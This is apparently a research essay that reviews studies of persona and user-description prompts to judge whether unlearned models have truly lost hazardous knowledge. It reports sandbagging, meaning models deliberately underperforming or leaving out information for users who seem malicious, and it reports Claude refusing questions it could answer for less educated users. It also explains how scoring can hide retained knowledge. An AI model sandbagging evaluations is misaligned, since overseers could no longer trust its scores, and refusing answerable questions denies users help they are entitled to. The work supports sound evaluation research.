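The new interval is consistent with a small effect but not with one close to the original. Women scored 0.37 standard deviations lower than men overall, but the instructions made no difference to the gap. Earlier reviews of published studies had estimated the average effect on women and girls at between 0.24 and 0.48. Flore and colleagues had warned that such averages might be too high because journals tend to publish positive results, and the new data support that warning.

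### What defenders of the theory reply

In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy, a former doctoral student of Steele's, argues that people can feel threatened by a stereotype without scoring lower. Murphy expects scores to fall only when the person is actively worried about the stereotype, the test has real consequences for their future or identity, and the questions push them to their limits. Murphy also argues that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, partly because of research on stereotype threat, and reports that a forthcoming meta-analysis still finds effects of race.

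The distinction is consistent with the original definition, which describes being "at risk of confirming" a stereotype. Yet the main hypothesis of the 1995 experiments was that this risk interferes with performance, and that claim is the one that matters for testing. The three conditions are also hard to pin down. Pupils in the Dutch classrooms had little at stake, but so did the Stanford students, whom Steele and Aronson paid ten dollars. The calculus candidates had a great deal at stake, and in their case defenders of the theory argued that the examination had already threatened everyone. Stoevenbelt, Flore and their co-authors (2022) used students' earlier performance to work out how hard a test was for them and how much they identified with the subject. Neither predicted a larger effect, and they suspect that earlier findings to the contrary were false positives.

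*On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance* (2026), a commentary on the eight replications, reasonably concludes that the theory must now specify in advance where an effect should appear. It adds that brief changes of context have generally had smaller and less widespread effects on mental performance than psychologists first assumed. The evidence now points to an average effect near zero for women and mathematics. The question is more open for race, because the large replications didn't test it. According to Murphy, a very large experiment with Black students is under way.

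### Failing on purpose

All these students were presumably trying to do well. Clinicians sometimes face people who aren't, such as a claimant who exaggerates memory loss to win compensation. They can detect this with a forced-choice test. The clinician shows the person 50 pictures, then presents each one beside a new picture and asks which they have seen before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would guess and get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 15 or lower only about three times in a thousand, so such a score strongly suggests that the person recognised the pictures and chose the wrong ones. The clinician can conclude much less from a score of 25, because a careful pretender can imitate guessing.

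The inference depends on the test-taker being forced to answer every question. Suppose an unlearned model writes free replies to 1,000 four-option questions. It gives no usable answer to 300 and guesses on the other 700, getting 175 right. An evaluator who counts missing answers as wrong will report 17.5%, a score that a model guessing on every question would get or fall below less than once in a million tests. Interpreted like the clinical result, this score would be overwhelming evidence of hidden knowledge, even though the model got exactly a quarter of its answers right, as guessing predicts. The 7.5-point shortfall from 25% comes entirely from the questions it did not answer.

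Examiners solved this problem long ago with a correction for guessing, which high-stakes tests such as the GRE used routinely for years. The corrected score is the number right minus a share of the number wrong:

$$\text{corrected score} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

Here $R$ is the number of right answers, $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $k$ is the number of options. Blanks count as neither right nor wrong. The model above scores 175 − 525/3 = 0, which is the expected score for guessing, regardless of how many questions are skipped. If the evaluator has ruled out a habit of choosing one letter, a score well below zero would mean that the model was avoiding correct answers. A score of zero does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, because it might have been able to answer the 300 questions it skipped. If it refused them, it probably recognised the subject as dangerous, but it could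 do that without being able to answer the questions.

### What applies to language models

The usual explanation of stereotype threat is that worry takes up working memory, which people use to hold the parts of a problem while they solve it. The evidence for this in people is mixed. Steele and Aronson found no difference in reported anxiety, while Cheryan and Bodenhausen found that women reported worse concentration after the ethnicity prime, which accounted for part of the drop in accuracy. Nothing in a benchmark test of a model obviously corresponds to this. When the evaluator compares the probabilities of the answer letters, the model has no time limit and receives each question separately, so earlier failures can't affect later answers. Working more slowly, which lost the Stanford students many answers, can't lower the model's score.

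Steele and Aronson reminded students of who they were and asked them to try hard. Telling a model to answer as a five-year-old would changes the task itself, and the nearest human parallel is a claimant who performs badly on purpose. A user persona resembles these experiments even less, since it leaves the test-taker's identity alone. So we can't predict the effect of personas from either the original −0.82 or the near-zero effect in the replications. Only experiments on models can settle how large it is.

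The methods transfer better than the findings. Steele and Aronson tested two groups under each of two framings, and an evaluator needs the same design to compare an original model with an unlearned one. They also counted finished questions separately from accuracy. The pupils whose numerical scores stopped tracking ability are a reason to examine results by subject and difficulty, because a persona could raise scores on one topic and lower them on another without changing the average. The replications show that testing small samples and choosing the analysis afterwards can produce unreliable results. An evaluator who tests 50 personas on 12 topics makes 600 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 30 would look significant even if no persona had any effect.

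An evaluator with only two models could not use the statistical method of Wicherts and colleagues, which requires many test-takers of varying ability. They point to a related approach that looks for individual questions on which equally able people from different groups have different chances of success. With people, researchers have to estimate who is equally able, so they can miss a bias that affects every subtest in proportion. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running the same weights with and without the persona, which would reveal even a proportional drop across the whole test.

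## What happens to accuracy when a model is given a persona

Many researchers have run the same weights with and without a persona, using models that have not undergone unlearning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives a reason to expect the persona to make a difference. In its account, a language model first learns to predict text by and about a vast range of people. To predict what someone in a story will say next, it has to represent what that person wants and believes. Further training then refines one such character, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. A prompt that begins "You are a retired plumber" would get the same weights to simulate a different character.

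### Characters who know different things

Marks and colleagues write mainly about traits such as honesty and malice. They come closest to discussing knowledge in an appendix, where they imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. They use the example to show that a model could deceive people without simulating a liar. Both outcomes are also examples of suppression, because the weights still hold the results that an honest Alice would give.

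An experiment they cite points the same way. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. On this account, the training made the model more likely to simulate someone from the nineteenth century. The modern number was presumably still in the weights, since the training didn't involve the number of states.

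Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their proposal explains. If a trained model only simulated characters, then training the Assistant to avoid a subject should leave other characters free to discuss it. Yet when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a set of instructions for making anthrax, outside any conversation, it changed the subject every time. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything else the model writes. They also think the proposal may become less useful as developers scale up the later stages of training, although they saw no sign of this during 2025. So the proposal is a reason to test personas, but it doesn't predict how large their effect will be or whether a role can undo training against a particular subject.

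### Expert roles

The idea that a role improves answers is older than the proposal. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested 162 roles, from "mother" to "software engineer", on 2,410 MMLU questions with open models from four families. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Most made no difference and some lowered accuracy. For two Qwen models, none of the 162 roles made a difference. One of the models tested was a version of Mistral-7B, which is closely related to the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues used for unlearning.

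Zheng and colleagues also picked whichever role had led to the right answer on each question, and this raised accuracy significantly. But picking this way would also raise the accuracy of a model that guesses at random, since ten independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. Someone looking for dangerous information has no answer key and would need to choose the role in advance. The automatic methods that Zheng and colleagues tried for choosing a role often did no better than picking one at random.

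*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Wharton School, used harder questions and commercial models. Six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered the 198 science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65%. They also answered 300 ten-option questions on engineering, law and chemistry from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The expert prompts described "a world-class expert" in a field such as physics or law. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

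On GPQA, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained modestly from all five expert roles, including 8.9 percentage points from the engineer role. The baseline was not quite neutral, because its system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the question) described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". If praise raises accuracy, the baseline scores may already include some of that gain.

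More specific expert personas may do slightly better. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, using expert roles matched to each task. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. When the role named a fairly narrow field, such as ancient history rather than history, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of the tasks. With even narrower roles, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

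*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but the extra text could also lower accuracy regardless of what it describes. They attribute another of their results mostly to added length. Models that developers had trained on the worked solutions of a stronger reasoning model improved at open-ended reasoning, coding and science questions with every persona, and the matching expert had almost no advantage over a random one.

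Two other studies also found no general benefit. In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026), the effect of a role on knowledge questions depended on the model, the subject and the language of the prompt. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found small differences in overall quality and larger ones in style. An expert role usually changes an ordinary model's accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and the direction is hard to predict.

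### Names, colours and identities

A role can change accuracy even when it is irrelevant to the questions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave each model one of twelve names, as in "Your name is Gustavo", or one of six favourite colours, and found drops of almost 30 points. Their measure exaggerates the usual effect because it takes the worst name or colour for each task. If names only added noise, the lowest of twelve scores would still be about 1.6 standard deviations below their average. A drop of nearly 30 points is too large for chance on tasks with at least 200 questions, but it is also the most extreme of over 4,000 combinations of model, task and persona. A regression across all the personas found that names and colours significantly lowered accuracy on average, which is better evidence than the largest drops.

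The effects can be much larger when the model associates an identity with low ability. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava et al., 2024) assigned 19 identities to four models and tested them on 24 sets of questions. When ChatGPT-3.5 took the role of a physically disabled person, its average score was 33% lower in relative terms than in the role of an able-bodied person, comparable to a fall from 60% to 40%. When asked directly, the same model rejected the idea that disability affects mathematical ability. One of the three persona instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which may have encouraged stereotypes.

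Gupta and colleagues separated refusals from mistakes. When ChatGPT-3.5 was given the persona of a physically disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals, typically because it claimed that such a person could not do the task. For personas based on race, gender or politics, refusals made up less than 11% of the errors. The researchers then compared pairs of personas on only the questions that the model had answered under both, and still found large differences in accuracy. The model was 39% less accurate on college mathematics as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, although that comparison used one run on at most 99 questions. A persona can therefore reduce both how often a model answers and how accurate its answers are.

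On history questions, the physically disabled persona scored 70.6% lower than the able-bodied one. The researchers tried to close such gaps with eleven general instructions, such as telling the model not to refuse, but the history gap was still 76.0% with the instruction that worked best overall. When they changed the role to "a physically disabled historian", the gap shrank to 2.5%. On law questions, a similar change reduced the gap from 41.7% to 0.5%. The weights were the same throughout, so the model had never lost the knowledge. An expert role can therefore restore most of a score that something else in the prompt has lowered, even though it does little for a model working normally.

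### Playing a weaker test-taker

Models do not reliably score lower when asked to play someone who knows little. The personas Basil and colleagues tested included a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler who believes that the moon is made of cheese. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the GPQA questions, and the toddler lowered GPT-4o's. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher as the young child. The researchers consider this a quirk of the model, but it may also be chance, since the study made dozens of comparisons.

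Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, gave much fuller instructions because a single sentence about a below-average pupil had made no difference in early trials. Their final prompt listed the pupil's difficulties, such as careless errors and a need to count on fingers, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. They used 100 school mathematics problems and averaged three runs. In the last column of this table, the model also had to review its answer and revise it to fit the role better.

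| Model | No persona | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Four of the seven models lost between 12 and 29 points before any revision and the other three barely changed, although the paper's introduction describes most of the drops as smaller than 5%. OpenAI's o1 often wrote down a pupil's mistake and then corrected it, so its answers sounded weaker but were still right. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that o1 had learned in training to check its work and kept doing so in the role. Descriptions of a strong pupil made little difference to any model.

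In newer models, a persona also changes voice more than accuracy. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open reasoning models on 1,568 four-option exam questions in six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. With only the role in the prompt, average accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the score without a role. The models still correctly answered between 81% and 90% of the questions above the role's school level.

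The researchers then told the models to reply "idk" to anything beyond the role's ability. On questions above the role's level, Gemma-4-E4B fell from 84.4% to 37.2% and Qwen3.5-4B from 89.8% to 43.4%, while OLMo-3-7B stayed at about 80%. Sarapat and colleagues counted replies without a usable option as wrong, so every "idk" lowered the score. To reply "idk", a model only has to recognise that a question is too hard for a child. OLMo-3-7B's score fell sharply only when the researchers also began its reply for it with a reminder of the role. Its accuracy then dropped to 24.9% on the harder questions, but also from 88.1% to 51.1% on questions within the role's level.

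Larger models are no more convincing when they imitate children. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The models were told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old would, and that the pupil might sometimes be wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, while the pupils in the main comparison group averaged 68.7%. Each question came with the text it was about, so the test measured reading and did not require the models to hide facts they had learned in training.

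Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, used a subtler prompt that described a pupil's family income, parents' education and preparation for the SAT. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 28 mathematics questions correctly as each of 15 pupils. A score of 100% leaves no room for improvement, and a pupil from a poor family can get full marks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95.0% as pupils from poorer families and 91.1% as pupils from richer ones, the reverse of the pattern among real candidates. The difference was in the same direction in a repeat with 45 pupils and 54 questions. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may explain the reversal. The experiment compares the pupils only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of the descriptions raised or lowered Claude's accuracy.

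Education researchers run into this problem when they try to simulate realistic pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "competence paradox", since a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned and still draws on expert knowledge when it reasons as a novice. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (November 2026) calls it "competence leakage". In the story of Alice and Bob, this means that a model asked for Bob usually answers with much of what Alice knows. That counts against a simple reading of the story, in which each character has a separate store of knowledge and the prompt selects one.

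### Why scores fall more easily than they rise

Personas often don't change accuracy, but when they do, the large changes are mostly drops. The biggest average gain in the Wharton experiments was under 10 points, while two of the models asked to play a weak pupil lost 25 points or more. A plausible reason is that developers train an ordinary model to answer as well as it can without a persona. A persona gives the model no new facts unless its description contains some, so otherwise it can help only if the model was using what it already knew poorly. It can lower accuracy in several ways, for instance by leading the model to refuse or to imitate someone's mistakes.

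The asymmetry is partly due to Claude 3.5 Sonnet starting at 99% on the mathematics problems, where it could lose up to 99 points but gain only one. This can't be the whole explanation, because expert roles also failed to help on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and Basil and colleagues chose the MMLU-Pro subjects partly because scores there left room for improvement.

The default framing therefore gives a fairly good estimate of how well an ordinary model can do on a multiple-choice test. The estimate may be a few points low, but an evaluator who tries dozens of roles is unlikely to find one that raises the score much. Other changes, such as letting the model reason before it answers, may raise it more.

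The scoring method also affects the size of the asymmetry. Gupta and colleagues and Sarapat and colleagues had the models write out their answers, so refusals and "idk" replies lowered the scores. Some of the largest drops might shrink if answers were scored by comparing answer letters, as Li and colleagues did, although a drop caused by imitating mistakes could persist.

### When training has lowered the default score

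The case for trusting the default framing depends on how developers train ordinary models. It doesn't hold for an unlearned topic, because the developer has changed the weights until answers on that topic are close to guesses. Li and colleagues trained and tested RMU without assigned roles, so RMU may work best under the default framing. A score of 27% is already close to guessing, so if a role visibly changes the score, it will probably raise it.

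The disabled historian gives some idea of how this could happen. One part of the prompt lowered the score without removing the knowledge, and a few words about expertise restored most of the lost accuracy. Unlearning is different because it changes the weights. If RMU scrambles activations on hazardous text regardless of who the model is simulating, the role of a virologist won't restore anything. Claude's refusal to continue the anthrax document shows that training against a subject can extend beyond the Assistant. But if unlearning has taught the model something closer to switching from Alice to Bob, the role might switch it back. Experiments on ordinary models can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers would need to test unlearned models directly.

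Expert roles rarely raise an ordinary model's score by more than a few points. If the role of a virologist raised an unlearned model's score from 27% to 45%, as in the invented case B, a developer could not plausibly dismiss the rise as just the effect of a better way of asking.

A developer also can't cite the Wharton report as a reason to leave expert roles out of the test. Basil and colleagues showed that such roles add little when a model is already trying to answer correctly, but an unlearned model doesn't do that by default on the hazardous topic.

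## What happens to accuracy when the prompt describes the person asking

People who use a chatbot rarely give it a role, but they often reveal something about themselves, such as their job, their home country or what they plan to do with the answer. A model can use these details to choose its vocabulary or decide whether to help. They shouldn't affect which answer it picks on a multiple-choice question. Experiments on models that had not undergone unlearning show that these details sometimes do, but more often they change whether the model answers and how much it says.

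### Biographies of the user

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. They used 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. In one experiment, each pair of biographies described two people from the same country with the same hobbies and interests but different amounts of education. The three models had this accuracy on SciQ, in percent:

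| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On TruthfulQA, the biography of the less educated Iranian lowered Claude's accuracy from 78.2% to 66.2% but raised Llama 3's from 44.1% to 50.1%. GPT-4's accuracy stayed within two points of its original score with all four biographies.

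Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that models underperform for users who have less education, speak weaker English or come from outside the United States. Claude's scores fit that conclusion, but Llama 3's SciQ scores fit it less well, since the model lost 21 points with the more educated American and only 14 with the less educated one. In another experiment, the researchers described educated Americans with biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, and Llama 3 scored 89.1% and 90.2%, slightly better than with no biography. Descriptions of similar users thus led to scores more than 20 points apart. With so few texts for each kind of user, a significant drop shows that a particular text lowered the score, but not that the user's education did.

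Six more biographies of less educated people, a man and a woman from each of the United States, Iran and China, had more consistent effects, and all six lowered every model's SciQ score. GPT-4 lost two or three points and Llama 3 lost 12 to 15. Claude lost three or four points with the American biographies and 11 to 16 with the Iranian and Chinese ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) acknowledged that the biographies they had generated with a language model were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

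The models wrote out their answers and a refusal counted as a failure, so a drop in score could come from more refusals or more wrong answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% for every group, so nearly all of Llama 3's lost points came from wrong answers. Claude's drop had both causes. Its accuracy on the two tests fell by about 11 points on average across the five less educated Iranian and Chinese users with published scores, while its refusals of less educated foreign users rose by about seven points. Even if Claude would have answered all the extra refused questions correctly, wrong answers would still account for about a third of the drop.

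Claude refused some questions that it could answer. It told one user from a small village that it couldn't answer confidently "based on the background you shared", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that in many such cases it answered the same question correctly for other users. For less educated users from Iran and Russia, the subjects it refused included nuclear power, weapons and drugs. Hazard benchmarks cover similar subjects, so an evaluator could easily mistake such refusals for successful unlearning.

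Some of the wrong answers may instead have come from Claude treating the biography as a role to play. It sometimes imitated the user's supposed way of speaking, and one reply included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English". The biographies were in the first person and came with no instructions on how to treat them. If Claude was playing a role, part of the effect comes from assigned personas rather than user personas. An evaluator could reduce this ambiguity by stating that the biography describes the user.

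The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, but it tested models from the first half of 2024, several generations behind those now in use. GPT-4 was already much less affected than the other two. The experiment shows that describing the user can greatly lower accuracy in some models, but not how common this is today.

### What users reveal without stating it

Users also reveal who they are through their choice of words and earlier messages. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before new questions on subjects like medicine, law and government benefits. For most subjects, they compared the probabilities that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to "Yes" and "No", much as Li and colleagues compared answer letters, so refusals could not affect the result. In some subjects, answers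 differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions.

With thousands of conversations, however, a very small difference can be statistically significant. The average shifts by gender and ethnicity were roughly 0.1 or less in log odds, which would change a 50% probability by two or three percentage points at most. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to shift. They measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. On a hazard benchmark, shifts of this size would mostly affect questions on which two options were already almost equally likely.

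Stating an identity and revealing it through dialect can have opposite effects on refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, and hardly ever when the request was in a dialect. The prompts that stated an identity also gave the user's sex and occupation, which the dialect prompts did not, so those details may explain some of the difference. The study measured how closely each answer resembled a Wikipedia sentence, so its results concern the models' willingness to answer and their wording more than their accuracy.

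The quality of the user's English can also affect the reply. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open models requests for writing help, in versions ranging from fluent to much less fluent. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they gave less fluent and generally worse responses to less fluent requests. This is a real loss of quality, because in a writing task the user wants the text itself, but it does not show whether the models would also have chosen wrong answers to factual questions.

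Accuracy suffers more when the user suggests an answer than when the prompt only describes the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that when the user stated an opinion, accuracy on the philosophy and law questions of MMLU-Pro fell by an average of 14 to 16 percentage points, and by about 30 in the worst-affected model. Adding personal information about the user did not systematically increase the drop. An evaluator who writes a persona such as "I'm a chemist and I'm fairly sure it's B" would therefore mainly measure the effect of the suggestion.

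Long personal histories may still reduce accuracy on their own. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), small language models played users who learned facts from a larger model. Their accuracy afterwards was 10.5% lower on average if the larger model had drawn on the user's history. This evidence about the larger model is indirect, because the researchers scored the simulated users, and limited, because they tested only 100 questions.

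### A malicious user with an innocent question

A user's intent is more relevant to a hazard benchmark than their education or dialect. In 2026 a group of researchers tested whether models give worse answers to people who seem malicious, even when the question is harmless. They were looking for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, in models that nobody had trained or told to underperform.

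The researchers' main test used 494 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of requests for medical advice. Each prompt has a list of criteria worth positive or negative points, such as recommending a suitable drug, and a response's score is its total points divided by the maximum available. The researchers paraphrased every prompt twice, producing a malicious version and a control version. In one pair, a woman says that her 76-year-old husband woke up slurring his words and drooling. In the malicious version, she noticed this while sorting fake receipts for charity donations she had pocketed. In the control version, she was sorting pledge receipts for a charity drive she had organised.

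The control version matters because a story's extra length could lower the score by itself. But the two stories are hard to match. In an early version of another test, the malicious user wanted material for a racist tweet and the innocent user wanted it for a professional report. A model could reasonably give more detail for a report than for a tweet, regardless of the user's character, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to remove that difference.

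They then excluded every refusal, including partial answers in which the model said it was withholding something for ethical reasons. They also excluded answers that gave ethics at least as much emphasis as medicine. If either answer in a pair was excluded, they dropped both for that model. Each model's two scores therefore cover the same questions, but scores for different models can cover different questions, so they shouldn't be compared across models.

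Even after these exclusions, malicious users received shorter answers with fewer points of advice, which lowered the scores. To check whether the advice itself was also worse, the researchers used a language model to find claims and recommendations on which the two answers contradicted each other, then had a model judge each one separately, without seeing the rest of the answer. They found no consistent difference in correctness or quality.

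A second test asked models to review scientific literature from memory. They tended to cite fewer papers and make fewer factual claims for malicious users, though not consistently. Neither the share of cited papers that were invented nor the share of claims that the cited papers supported changed consistently. In a small programming test, the code that models wrote for malicious users worked as well as the code they wrote for innocent ones.

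The researchers describe the effects as small and not always consistent, and are cautious about calling them sandbagging. HealthBench tends to reward long answers, and many of its criteria give points for content that doesn't directly address the user's main question. A model may also refuse part of a request without saying so, which the exclusions would miss. Dropping every answer that mentioned ethics made little difference to the results, although the evidence became weaker for models that lost many answers. Open models that other developers had modified not to refuse showed a similar pattern, which is some evidence against refusal as the explanation, but those models still refused occasionally.

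### A criminal user with a hazardous question

The same researchers also ran the published test closest to personas and unlearning. They took multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and rewrote them to imply that the user was a terrorist or another kind of criminal. If a model refused, they sampled new replies until it answered, and they excluded questions it never answered, so the scores reflected accuracy only on questions the model answered. With one exception, implying that the user was a criminal did not lower the models' scores.

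Of the models tested, only Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B put their answers in the wrong format more often when the user seemed to be a criminal. The evidence was far stronger for the smaller model (p = 6 × 10⁻¹³) than for the larger one (p = 0.011). Correctly formatted answers were equally accurate for criminal and innocent users.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions for each persona and is right on 60% of the answers it formats correctly. If it formats 980 answers correctly for an innocent user and 800 for a criminal, a program that marks incorrectly formatted answers as wrong will report accuracies of 58.8% and 48%. The difference of almost 11 points comes entirely from formatting, but it could look like a loss of knowledge. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters would avoid this problem.

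The test is limited evidence that user personas don't affect accuracy. It excluded questions that a model never agreed to answer, and these may well have been the most dangerous ones. Four-option questions also look like an exam, whoever claims to be asking. *Playing Dumb* reports that, in early trials, recent models took a question for a test whenever it came with answer options, even if the wording was casual. A model that recognises a test may give little weight to a terrorist persona, so personas could affect accuracy more in a conversation that seems real.

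*Playing Dumb* turned multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP into open questions, each with a formal version that resembled an exam and a casual version that resembled a message from an ordinary user. In three recent models that were not instructed to underperform, the difference in accuracy between the two versions was negligible, again excluding refusals. This agrees with the multiple-choice result, although a casual user is a much milder persona than a criminal. By comparison, models instructed to underperform can score much lower on WMDP with their knowledge intact, as *AI Sandbagging* also reports.

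*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, varied who would benefit from a correct answer. The researchers first measured how five leading models ranked 72 organisations and other entities. When users asked which of two entities to donate to, all five refused more often if the choice involved entities they ranked low. The researchers then told the models that the user was in a competition and would donate the prize to one of these entities. On 9,427 yes-or-no reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the prize would go to entities they ranked high, and one was less accurate. In the model with the clearest positive effect, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 questions.

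Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on general assistant tasks or on hacking challenges, which are closer to a dangerous capability. But they used only 16 hacking challenges and ten entities, and say the test could have missed small effects. They suggest that when a user asks for help with a task, training to be helpful may outweigh any preferences the models have.

### Willingness, completeness and knowledge

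These experiments measured willingness, completeness and knowledge, which a single score can combine. Willingness is whether the model gives a usable answer, as measured by the answer rate. Completeness is how much of the relevant information an answer contains. Knowledge, as measured by a multiple-choice test, is whether the model can recognise the right option. Implied malice sometimes reduced willingness and completeness, but the researchers found no sign that it affected knowledge.

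Open-ended and multiple-choice tests can therefore give different results for the same model. Suppose a model knows six relevant facts and states all six to an innocent user but only four to a suspicious one. On an open-ended test that awards one point per fact, its answers will score 100% and 67%. On a multiple-choice test with one question per fact, it will score 100% both times. If unlearning had instead removed two of the facts, the model would state four to either user and again score 67% on the open-ended test. That score alone does not show whether the model lacks the missing facts or left them out, unless the evaluator also varies the user or asks about each fact directly.

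The multiple-choice score is more informative here about whether unlearning removed knowledge, because the model has less opportunity to leave things out. The open-ended score better reflects how much help a person would get from one reply. But a person who receives four facts can ask a follow-up question, so a low open-ended score is weak evidence of what a persistent user could obtain.

Certifying a model on its answers to users who announce bad intentions would also be a mistake, because someone planning an attack has every reason to seem harmless. The user personas that matter most for certification are those that raise the score. In the experiments on ordinary models, such gains were rare and fairly small. Claude 3 Opus gained four points on TruthfulQA with one biography of an educated Chinese man, and Llama 3's largest gain on that test was about six points.

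As with expert roles, the gains might be larger in an unlearned model. The test with criminal users is a useful comparison because that persona did not change ordinary models' accuracy on correctly formatted answers. If the same persona, or its innocent counterpart, changed an unlearned model's accuracy on the same questions, that would show an interaction between the persona and unlearning that neither refusals nor formatting could explain.

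## What unlearned models score when the prompt is changed

Researchers have tested unlearned models with paraphrases, translations, worked examples, unrelated filler text and follow-up questions, but they have rarely varied who the model is supposed to be or who is asking. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, comes closest to doing so. One of its three prompt changes starts by telling the model what kind of AI it is, but the same prompt also urges the model to ignore its refusal training, and the questions are not about hazards. The experiments in this section therefore bear on personas only by analogy. They test whether a model still scores low after prompt changes that should make no difference if it has lost the knowledge.

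### The rise of 1,750%

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran an early set of these tests on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used RMU and a second method, LLMU, which runs training backwards on hazardous text while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original. They then rephrased the questions, translated them or put worked examples from other subjects in front. These changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%.

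That figure comes from Llama unlearned with LLMU and tested on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where a translation raised the score from 1.0% to 17.8%. Both scores are below chance. Doshi and Stickland had the model generate its answer and counted anything other than one of the options as wrong. When the model did give an option, its accuracy was 51.4% before the change and 46.8% after it, about the same as the original model's 46.6%. Dividing each score by the corresponding accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered, which rose from about 2% to 38%. Its first score was therefore low because it rarely answered.

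With the plain prompt, the model answered only about 40 of 1,987 questions, so the 51.4% is uncertain by about 16 points either way. The questions it answered may also have been the easier ones, so it could match the original model's average and still have lost the harder material. But 46.8% on about 750 questions is far above guessing, so the model had kept some knowledge that a score of 1.0% did not reflect.

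The same division works for every WMDP test in which a changed prompt raised the score. Each cell in this table gives the percentage with the plain prompt, then with the most effective change. The last column counts every unusable reply as 25% correct, as if the model had guessed.

| Model, method and subject | Score | Answer rate | Accuracy when answering | Score with guesses filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
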